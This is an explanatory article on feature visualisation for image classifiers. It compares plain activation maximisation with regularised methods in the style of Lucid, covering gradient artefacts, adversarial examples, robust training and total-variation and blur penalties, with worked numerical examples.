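# Regularised feature visualisation in the style of Lucid, compared with plain activation maximisation

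## What it means to visualise a unit by optimisation

Feature visualisation is a way of studying a neural network by generating an input to which a chosen part of the network responds strongly. Most of the work concerns networks that classify images, because people can look at the generated inputs. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels little by little to increase one number inside the network. Without other constraints, this search usually ends in another kind of noise, so researchers add penalties, random transformations or a different mathematical description of the image to get readable pictures. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the best-known recipe of this kind, which the code library Lucid implements. These additions also change which picture the search finds, so they can change what a person concludes about the network.

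### Layers, channels and gradients

A convolutional image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "ladybird" or "school bus". It computes the scores in stages called layers, each working on the output of the one before. A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. In most networks it then sets negative sums to zero. The weights are set during training and stay fixed during visualisation.

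A filter's output at one position is an activation, and the slot that holds it is a neuron. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which can be drawn as a small map of where in the image the filter responds. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) drew all 256 channels of one layer, each with 13 × 13 activations, for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One channel responded to human and animal faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

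The last layer produces raw class scores, called logits, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to one. A "unit" is whatever part of the network someone chooses to visualise. It can be a neuron, a channel, a class output, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of channels.

The function s(x) gives the activation of a unit when the network processes the image x. The gradient of s with respect to the input lists, for each colour value of each pixel, the rate at which s would change if that value alone changed slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the gradient as a local linear approximation. Close to a given image x₀, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels,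 s(x) ≈ s(x₀) + g · (x − x₀), where g is the gradient at x₀, but the approximation fails further away.

### The search

To visualise a unit by optimisation is to look for

x* = argmax s(x),

the image x at which s is largest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the problem with one condition attached, that the image have a fixed norm, ‖x‖ = ρ. The simplest unit shows why some limit is necessary. If s(x) = w · x for a filter w, then doubling the contrast of the image doubles the activation, and no maximum exists. With the norm held at ρ the best image is ρw/‖w‖, which is the filter itself, rescaled. Researchers had long inspected first-layer filters by displaying them as pictures, and Erhan and colleagues wanted something equivalent for deeper layers, where the nonlinear steps in between rule out any such formula.

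What remains is gradient ascent, which repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∂s/∂x,

with the gradient taken at the current image xₜ and a small step size η. Take the 227 × 227 colour images that Yosinski and colleagues used, which hold about 155,000 numbers. The program fills them with random values, runs the network forwards and reads off s. It then runs backpropagation and obtains a gradient of the same shape as the image. Suppose the gradient is 0.2 at one colour value and −0.1 at another, and η is 0.05. The step raises the one by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.005, and the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0025 in the activation from these two alone. That is tiny, but every other value in the image moves in a helpful direction as well. The new image has a new gradient, so the program computes it afresh and steps again. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps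 for most of their pictures.

The procedure works like training, except that it keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. It also guarantees only a local optimum, in this case an image that no small change can improve as a way to activate the unit. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting images per unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. They also tested each unit's best image on the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from. But their networks were small and trained on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images, so neither finding necessarily holds for a large classifier.

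### What to maximise

Olah and colleagues list five objectives. In the notation below, x and y give a position in a layer, z a channel and k a class.

| Objective | Quantity to raise | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] | one filter at one position |
| Channel | layer[:, :, z], averaged over positions | one filter at all positions |
| Whole layer ("DeepDream") | layer[:, :, :]², the squared activations | the layer taken together |
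| Class logit | the score for class k before softmax | evidence for a class |
| Class probability | the value for class k after softmax | a class as against its rivals |

The choice between neuron and channel mostly affects the layout of the picture. A convolution treats all positions alike, so a pattern that excites a channel in one corner will excite it in any other, and averaging over positions rewards repetition. According to Lucent's *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for a later version of Lucid, a channel image should show its pattern many times and a neuron image should show it once. Most of the pictures in the 2017 article are channel images. The whole-layer objective is named after DeepDream, Google's earlier program for making hallucinatory pictures, and is better suited to studying a layer than a single filter.

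Optimisation can raise a class's probability without raising its logit, by lowering the logits of other classes. The probability of class k is e^(zₖ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j, where z now stands for the logits. If three classes each have a logit of 2, each has probability one third. Raising the target's logit to 5 brings its probability to 0.91. Leaving the target's logit at 2 and lowering the other two to −1 also gives a probability of 0.91, but the image then contains no more evidence for the target than it did at the start. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for maximising scores (logits). When they tried maximising probabilities, the results "were not visually prominent".

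Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they were less certain why. Perhaps the softmax function is hard to optimise through. To get around that, they tried a logarithmic form of the objective, which has the same maximum and is usually easier to optimise, but they saw no improvement over raw probabilities. This slightly supports the standard explanation, although they were reporting their experience, not a controlled comparison.

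There is still a case for optimising probabilities. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. Such an image may miss whatever is particular to hartebeests. A softmax probability depends on how far a class's score exceeds the others, so optimising it suits someone who wants to know what distinguishes that class. Olah and colleagues add that probabilities become a sensible target once a strong generative model keeps the image realistic.

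### Why not just look at photographs?

An older and simpler way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large set of real images through the network, record s(x) for each, and look at the highest-scoring images, often the top nine. Because these dataset examples are real images, they cannot be artefacts of the optimiser.

The dataset images that most activate a unit are hard to interpret for other reasons. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the top image shows a bird on a branch, and a viewer can't tell from it whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the most informative image. And a short list of top images can leave out part of what the unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that responded to flowers on a blanket in front of their webcam, although none of its top nine images contained flowers. The optimised images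 for that channel did partly show flowers.

Olah and colleagues argue for synthesis because it separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside the causes. In photographs, objects appear with their surroundings and all their parts. Optimisation starts from noise, and nothing pushes it to add features that leave the activation unchanged. They illustrate this with units from GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier also known as InceptionV1. The photographs for one unit suggest baseballs, but the synthesised image suggests stripes. For another unit, the photographs suggest animal faces, but the synthesised image suggests only snouts.

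I take the argument to be sound, but narrower than it may sound.

A synthesised image shows that certain patterns are enough to activate a unit strongly when little else is present, but not that they account for the unit's activity on ordinary photographs, where activations are usually lower and other cues may be responsible. Dataset examples also cover the middle of the activation range, whereas optimisation generally returns one extreme case. Olah and colleagues use both, guessing from the synthesised images what a unit responds to and then checking the guess against photographs. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of image better helps people predict a unit's activity.

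### Two searches under one name

Plain activation maximisation is gradient ascent on the pixels to raise s(x), constrained only by the permitted range of pixel values or a limit on the norm. Regularised feature visualisation adds something to this search that favours images people can interpret. One method is to subtract a penalty R(x), for instance on differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the search maximises s(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's weight. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image randomly before each step, which removes the advantage of patterns that work only at one exact placement. A third is to change the parameterisation, so that the optimiser adjusts some other set of numbers from which the program computes the pixels. This changes the path the search takes but leaves the objective the same.

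The literature uses "activation maximisation" for both plain and regularised methods. Erhan and colleagues coined the term for their norm-limited search, and the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues applies it to everything from unconstrained ascent to searches steered by a generative network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses it for a method with random transformations and Fourier coordinates, which is close to the 2017 method. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2017 article itself as an example of activation maximisation. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses the term for a Fourier search with two penalties. Readers therefore have to check the penalties, transformations and parameterisation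 in each paper's methods section before comparing images between papers.

The confusion arises partly because the regularised methods grew out of the plain one through small additions. Simonyan and colleagues applied the 2009 idea to a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes. They started from a blank image and maximised the class score minus λ‖x‖², a softer form of the norm limit. The resulting pictures were barely recognisable. In 2015 several groups added stronger measures. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, Mordvintsev and colleagues shifted the image at random between steps, and Yosinski and colleagues combined four regularisers, including a blur. In 2016 Mordvintsev evened out the frequencies in the gradient, and Nguyen and colleagues searched among the outputs of a trained image generator.

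The 2017 article therefore drew most of its ingredients from earlier work. According to its contributor notes, its biggest technical contribution is probably its treatment of preconditioning, a change in the coordinates of the search. The recipe is still in use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapted it to the image generator Stable Diffusion and applied it to sparse autoencoder features. These features are directions in the activations, found by a separately trained network, and each is meant to represent a single concept.

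### Lucid and Lucent

Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* announced Lucid as a library that builds on the company's DeepDream work. Lucid's tutorial divides a visualisation into three components that a user can change independently. The objective is the quantity to maximise. Objectives can be added together, so one line of code is enough to specify an image that excites two channels at once. The parameterisation determines how numbers become an image. The transformations are random disturbances applied to the image, which must still score well on the objective afterwards.

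This division makes the library convenient for comparing the two approaches. A user who passes an empty list of transformations and switches off the Fourier and colour options gets something close to plain activation maximisation. The unit, the optimiser and everything else stay the same, which is rarely true of images from different papers.

Lucid is research code maintained by volunteers, according to its own description. It does not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the machine-learning framework it is built on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

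Lim Swee Kiat adapted the library to PyTorch under the name Lucent, and Tom Lieberum developed it further and wrote documentation. Lucent keeps the three components and by default uses Fourier coordinates and a set of random transformations. According to Lucent's tutorial, turning the transformations off sometimes produces a plain grey image, probably because the optimiser finds no better image nearby. The project is still labelled "pre-alpha", and its last change was in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. The maintainer of a Lucent fork writes that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer runs with the current default libraries in Google Colab. Xplique's *Feature Visualization* module offers similar neuron, channel and layer objectives for Keras models.

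## Why plain activation maximisation produces noise

An unconstrained run does increase the activation. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the search space, and the images the run finds usually activate the unit far more strongly than any photograph does. But to a person these images look like "noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns", as Olah and colleagues write in *Feature Visualization*, even when the step size is carefully tuned. After a long run, some of what the unit detects in photographs tends to appear too, but the fine patterns dominate. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) also started the search from photographs, using ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier. The activation rose easily, but the final image often still looked like the starting photograph.

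### Checkerboards in the gradient

Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspected the operations that shrink the image as it passes through the network. One of these is the strided convolution, which moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. On a row of nine pixels, a filter (or kernel) three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9.

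| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times counted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If all three weights are 1 and the objective is the sum of the four outputs, the gradient is this row of counts. Gradient ascent then raises pixels 3, 5 and 7 twice as fast as their neighbours. The same pixels are favoured at every step, so the difference keeps growing. In a two-dimensional image, the counts along the two axes multiply, so the gradient is four times as large at some pixels as at others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the same pattern in networks that generate images. Those networks enlarge small grids using the same operation that backpropagation through a convolution performs.

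Real filters have unequal weights. With weights a, b and c, pixels 3, 5 and 7 receive a gradient of a + c, and pixels 2, 4, 6 and 8 receive b. The alternation disappears only if a + c = b, which ordinary training does nothing to encourage. Choosing a filter width that the stride divides evenly is not enough either. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. It covers every pixel once, but one pixel in each block of four gets a gradient of −1 while the others get 1. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) describes an extreme case, the 1 × 1 filter with stride 2 found in ResNets. It uses one position in four, so the other three receive no gradient through that layer.

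Max pooling, another way to shrink the image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. Backpropagation therefore sends the whole gradient to the position that held it. Those positions change with the image, which fits the belief of Odena and colleagues that max pooling causes the less orderly part of the noise. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) later measured the frequencies in the gradients of a ResNet-50 in *Saliency Strikes Back*. High-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step, and fell when they substituted average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so at least some of the noise comes from the architecture rather than from training.

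### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve strides or pooling. Take a linear unit, s(x) = w · x, with n weights. Change every pixel value by the same small amount e, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each value then adds e|wᵢ| to the activation, for a total gain of

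e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = emn,

where m is the average absolute weight. No pixel has moved by more than e, but the gain grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

An image might have n = 155,000 colour values, with an average absolute weight of m = 0.01. The smallest change that an 8-bit image can record is e = 1/255. If every value changes by e in the direction that increases the activation, the activation rises by emn, or about 6.1, although nobody could see the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights all have the same magnitude, the typical effect of random changes is em√n, or about 0.015, which is some 400 times smaller. This is why a network can barely respond to ordinary camera noise and still respond strongly to noise constructed by an optimiser.

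The optimal change copies the sign of each weight, so it looks like noise wherever neighbouring weights differ in sign. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression model, which converts a linear score into a probability. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, following the signs of the weights, the error rose to 99%. The pattern they added had no recognisable relation to a 3 or a 7. This model has no strides or pooling, so the effect doesn't require them.

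It is less clear how far the argument extends to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought such networks were close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply, and they changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with a single step along the signs of the gradient. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks are more non-linear along these directions than along random ones. The formula therefore gives a poor estimate of the gain in a deep network. Gradient ascent can still accumulate small gains because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

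### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example, such as the altered GoogLeNet photograph, is an ordinary input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. A standard way to make one is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a gradient step that favours a wrong class and pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original. Apart from the starting image and the distance limit, this is almost the same as plain activation maximisation of a class output. Olah and colleagues accordingly put adversarial examples at the unregularised end of their range of visualisation methods.

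An explanation of adversarial examples may therefore also explain the noise. Recent work has concentrated on superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present in amount aᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

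The second term, interference, is small in a photograph because few features are active. An optimiser can make it large by slightly activating many unrelated features in a combination that no photograph contains. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial changes look like noise because they mix so many unrelated features.

The evidence is strongest in small networks where researchers can control the amount of superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack from the geometry of such networks and compared it with the attacks that gradient steps found. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. They also found the predicted structure in larger image classifiers,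 mostly ones with an artificially narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Both papers study attacks, so applying their results to images synthesised from noise is an inference, though a natural one.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to these perturbations. For each training image x with label y, the program searches for the small change δ that most increases the loss L, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed image:

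min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same unregularised search on standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, for units in the layer just before the class scores. The standard networks gave the meaningless images described above, while the adversarially trained ones gave recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. In the adversarially trained networks, a unit produced the same concept from different starting images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. The team also used Lucid to make regularised images of a standard network, VGG16, with random shifts and rotations. Judging by eye, they found these clearer than the standard networks' plain images but much less clear than the plain images from the adversarially trained network. The main experiments used only nine broad classes, such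 as "dog" and "insect", but the results for the full ImageNet were nearly identical.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) did the same with class scores and obtained realistic pictures without a penalty or a generative network. The search was helped by its starting image, which was sampled from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class and so already had the class's typical colours and rough layout. The search also stayed within a fixed distance of that image. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, whereas a standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, so the readable images describe a different, less accurate network than the standard one.

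*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reported a similar contrast in networks that predict brain responses. Adversarially trained models produced interpretable image changes. In standard models, much smaller changes shifted the predicted response, but a viewer could learn nothing useful from them.

Architecture alone doesn't explain the noise, because the two kinds of ResNet-50 have the same design but only one gives noisy images. Strides and pooling may make a noisy gradient likely, but the learned weights can evidently counteract it, as they would in the one-dimensional example if a + c equalled b.

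### Artefact or real preference?

The noise may be an artefact of downsampling and the large number of pixels, unrelated to how the network handles photographs. Alternatively, plain activation maximisation may be exposing fine patterns that the trained network uses but people can't interpret. A later section covers what each explanation would mean for a single unit.

Two experiments favour the artefact reading. Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that what remained predicted how the output changes near a photograph almost as well as the full gradient did. Herdt and colleagues replaced nearly all the strided downsampling in a ResNet-50 with a smoother operation trained to imitate it. The gradients became less noisy and accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, so the network evidently doesn't need the checkerboard to classify photographs.

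The checkerboard in the gradient correctly shows that the original network's output depends more on some pixels than on others. Herdt and colleagues found that their smoother networks did worse on a test that deletes pixels in order of estimated importance, and they suspect this is because the original networks rely on fewer pixels.

The best-known argument that the preference is real comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. A feature can meet these definitions even if people can't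 see it.

To test whether such features exist, they gave each training image a small adversarial change towards another class and relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained new classifiers on only these images and tested them on unmodified, correctly labelled ones.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
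|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest test because the visible content there consistently points to the wrong answer. Guessing would give about 10%. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new classifiers would have learned nothing useful about real images. Citing the 2017 article among others, Ilyas and colleagues argue that visualisation methods that impose a prior on explanations hide features that standard networks use to make predictions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical data.

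The result doesn't cover every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiments and separated changes that use predictive features from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. They checked whether a change that fooled one network also affected four others, identical except for their random starting weights. A sizeable share of the weakest attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used predictive features. Bugs were also easier to undo with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. About 86% of the changes designed not to transfer stopped working, and the network returned to the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial changes kept their effect about 95% of the time.

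Plain visualisation usually changes the image far more than a weak attack does. Crawford and colleagues did not test whether these findings carry over from class outputs to hidden units. If the findings do carry over, much of the noise would consist of predictive patterns, and mild random transformations might not remove it.

Further evidence comes from *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. On 10% of the images, only the standard network was right, and filtering out the high frequencies reduced its accuracy on that group from 100% to 23.7%. Some of this drop is a selection effect, since these were probably borderline images that any disturbance might cause it to misclassify. Fine detail could also mislead the standard network. On another 4.3% of images, only the adversarially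 trained network was right, and filtering corrected almost a third of the standard network's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then transplanted the fine detail from these misclassified images onto images that both networks had classified correctly. This transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the effect of the detail depended on how it lined up with the rest of the photograph. So a standard network may well rely on high frequencies without relying on the particular patterns that an optimiser builds from noise.

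## Total variation and other penalties on fine detail

The most direct way to reduce the noise is to penalise fine detail. In the penalised objective s(x) − λR(x), R(x) is large for images full of fine detail, and λ sets how much a given amount of detail must raise the activation to be kept. If λ is very large, the result is a flat image for any unit. *Feature Visualization* calls these methods frequency penalisation.

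### Total variation

The best-known choice of R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used it for a related problem, reconstructing a photograph from the activations it had produced in a network. Many images produce nearly the same activations, and the penalty steered the search towards smooth ones. If x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, their formula is

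R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2),

summed over all pixels and colours. On a single row of pixels, β = 1 gives the absolute form, Σ|xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|, and β = 2 gives the squared form, Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)².

| Row of eight pixels | Values | Absolute form | Squared form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternation | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 7 | 7 |
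| Ramp | 0, 1/7, 2/7, … 1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Faint alternation | 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55, … | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The row has seven neighbouring pairs. The edge contains one difference of 1 and the alternating row contains seven, so both forms penalise noise more than an edge of the same contrast. The ramp has seven differences of 1/7. Their absolute values add up to 1, but their squares add up to 7 × 1/49 = 1/7. The absolute form therefore gives a sudden change and a gradual one the same penalty, while the squared form penalises blur less than an edge. The squared form also penalises faint noise only weakly, which is a drawback because tiny changes to many pixels can raise an activation a great deal.

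On this evidence the absolute form looks like the better choice, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it (β = 1) left "spikes" in the image, which are isolated dots that differ sharply from their surroundings. Strides and pooling make the activation depend more on some pixels than on others, so the optimiser gains most by changing only the more influential pixels. The absolute form does little to prevent this because it penalises a shape according to its contrast and the length of its outline, and a dot has a very short outline. One white pixel on a black background scores less than 4, whereas a vertical edge through an image 224 pixels high scores 224. Under the squared form, spreading the dot into a broad, smooth bump lowers the penalty. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but also washed out the image.

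The longer paper *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015) applied the same penalty to activation maximisation and made β = 2 the default. A value of 1.5 also removed the spikes, though the image was still blurrier than with β = 1. According to a footnote, the β = 2 version is really a quadratic norm, although the earlier paper had called it total variation. Exponents below 1 match the pixel differences in real photographs better, but they make the spikes worse. This may be because the penalty has to compensate for the network's downsampling as well as match photographs.

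Total variation also doesn't depend on overall brightness, and its absolute form doesn't stop a pattern's contrast from growing if this raises the activation by more than it raises the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore added a penalty on the sixth power of each pixel's magnitude. This penalises a pixel at twice the typical magnitude 64 times as much as a typical one, and a pixel at half the typical magnitude 1/64 as much. They also imposed a hard limit on magnitude, but found that with the limit alone, pixels tended to get stuck at the extremes. They rescaled the penalties and the activation so that each would be around 1 for a reasonable image. Without this step, they had to tune the weights carefully for each type of representation.

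### L2 decay and blurring

The L2 penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used is the sum of squared pixel values, measured from the average image. It discourages extreme values but doesn't distinguish structure from noise. If the values in the table are measured from mid-grey, so that 0 becomes −0.5 and 1 becomes 0.5, the sharp edge and the full-contrast alternation both have an L2 penalty of 2. This may be partly why Simonyan and colleagues' pictures were barely recognisable.

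Yosinski and colleagues wrote their regularisers as operations on the image instead of terms in the objective. After each gradient step, the program replaces the image with a slightly more regular version of itself:

x ← r(x + η ∂s/∂x).

For L2 decay, r multiplies every pixel by 1 − θ, where θ is small. For Gaussian blurring, r replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Writing the method this way also allows operations that don't correspond to any penalty R, such as setting the least important pixels to zero.

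Blurring does correspond to a penalty. *Feature Visualization* describes it as an L2 penalty that depends on frequency. To see why, treat a row of pixels as a sum of waves and take a simple blur that gives each pixel half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. This multiplies the height of a wave by

h = ½ + ½ cos(2π/P),

where P is the wavelength in pixels. L2 decay multiplies the height of every wave by the same factor, 1 − θ. The blur is therefore L2 decay with a separate rate, 1 − h, for each wavelength.

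| Wavelength in pixels | Height lost in one blur | Height left after ten blurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 15% | 21% |
| 32 | 1% | 91% |

The squared form of total variation has the same effect. Its gradient at pixel i is proportional to 2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁, so a step that reduces it moves each pixel towards the average of its neighbours. With the right step size, this is exactly the blur in the table. Adding the squared form to the objective thus amounts to blurring the image slightly at every step. If the gradient is blurred instead of the image, fine detail can still build up when successive gradients keep adding it.

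For most of their pictures, Yosinski and colleagues used very weak L2 decay (θ = 0.0001) and a Gaussian blur one pixel wide every fourth step. Repeated Gaussian blurs combine into a wider one, so the 25 blurs in 100 steps are equivalent to a single blur five pixels wide, and fine detail survives only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

Yosinski and colleagues chose these values by trying 300 random combinations of settings and picking four after looking at the results. The four gave visibly different pictures of the same unit, the "gorilla" class output. The setting described above tended to show broad, low-frequency patterns, while a setting with no blur and strong decay (θ = 0.3) showed high-frequency ones. The researchers sensibly advise looking at all four together, since the settings partly determine how coarse the unit's preferred pattern appears. Because they chose settings that gave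 recognisable images, the images' recognisability is weak evidence about the network.

Bilateral filters are meant to blur noise without blurring edges. Like a simple blur, a bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, but it gives less weight to neighbours with very different values. Suppose we multiply each neighbour's weight in the simple blur above by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference in value and σ = 0.2. At the sharp edge in the first table, d = 1 and the factor is about 0.000004, so the edge stays sharp. In the faint alternation, d = 0.1 and the factor is 0.88, so a single pass removes about 94% of the contrast. But d is also 1 in the full-contrast alternation, so the filter leaves it almost untouched. Olah and colleagues, who credit the method to work by Mike Tyka in 2016, say it improves on blurring only slightly.

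### What the penalty is for, and what it wrongly removes

Mahendran and Vedaldi justify their penalties on the grounds that people use image classifiers on natural images, so there is comparatively little interest in how the networks behave on anything else. A perfect regulariser R would rule out all unnatural images, but nobody can write that function down, so they use smoothness as a stand-in. In effect, the penalty assumes that smooth images are more likely.

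Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the gradient exaggerates fine detail, which would be another reason to suppress it. In networks like theirs, the five first-layer edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. The next layer may need larger weights on the weakly active, high-frequency filters to use both kinds of information. Backpropagation multiplies by those same weights, so it would make disproportionately large changes to fine detail. If this explanation is correct, a penalty on high frequencies partly corrects a distortion in the gradient, as well as making the picture easier to read.

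However, the penalty depends only on the image, so it can't distinguish detail that exploits the network from detail that the unit was trained to detect. For example, take two linear units that each read a row of eight pixels with values between 0 and 1. The edge unit has a weight of −1 on the first four pixels and 1 on the last four. The stripe unit has weights of −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. Both have a maximum activation of 4. The table gives the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) in each case.

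| Penalty | Best image for the edge unit | Best image for the stripe unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Absolute form, λ = 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (one of several equally good images) |
| Squared form, λ = 2 | 0, 0, 0, ¼, ¾, 1, 1, 1 | 0, ¼, ¼, ½, ½, ¾, ¾, 1 |

With the absolute form, the stripes give the stripe unit an activation of 4 but incur a penalty of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, for a total of −0.2. A single step from 0 to 1 gives an activation of only 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.6, for a total of 0.4. The search therefore returns an edge, and a viewer would mistake the stripe unit for an edge detector. With the squared form, the same unit appears to respond most strongly to a gradual brightening. For the edge unit, the absolute form leaves the image unchanged and the squared form only softens it.

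Under the absolute form, the stripes survive intact if λ is below 0.5, and the best image is blank if λ is above 1. The edge unit keeps its edge until λ reaches 4. A value chosen because it gives clean pictures of shape detectors may therefore erase the pattern that a texture detector responds to. In this example, the stripe unit's activation falls from 4 to 1. Someone who runs the search at several values of λ and records s(x) each time could notice this warning sign, but someone who sees only the finished picture could not.

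Units in a deep network are nonlinear and take input from far more than eight pixels, but Yosinski and colleagues measured high-frequency filters in real networks, which shows that these networks do contain detectors for fine patterns. Olah and colleagues also criticise total variation and blurring because they "discourage legitimate high-frequency features like edges along with noise".

### How Lucid and other libraries implement the penalties

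Lucid includes these penalties but leaves them off by default. The basic call in its tutorial specifies only a layer and a channel. Olah and colleagues list no such penalty in the settings for their own pictures, which relied on random transformations and Fourier coordinates. An image made with Lucid may therefore not have used a total variation penalty.

The notebook in which Lucid reproduces the article's section on regularisation shows how to add penalties by hand. One cell visualises a channel of GoogLeNet in a 64 × 64 image and adds three terms to the objective:

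- an L1 term, based on absolute distance from mid-grey, with a weight of −0.05
- total variation, with a weight of −0.25
- a blur term, with a weight of −1

The same cell turns off the transformations, the Fourier coordinates and the colour correction. For comparison, the cell before it visualises the same channel for the same number of steps without any penalty. No other cell in the notebook uses these penalties.

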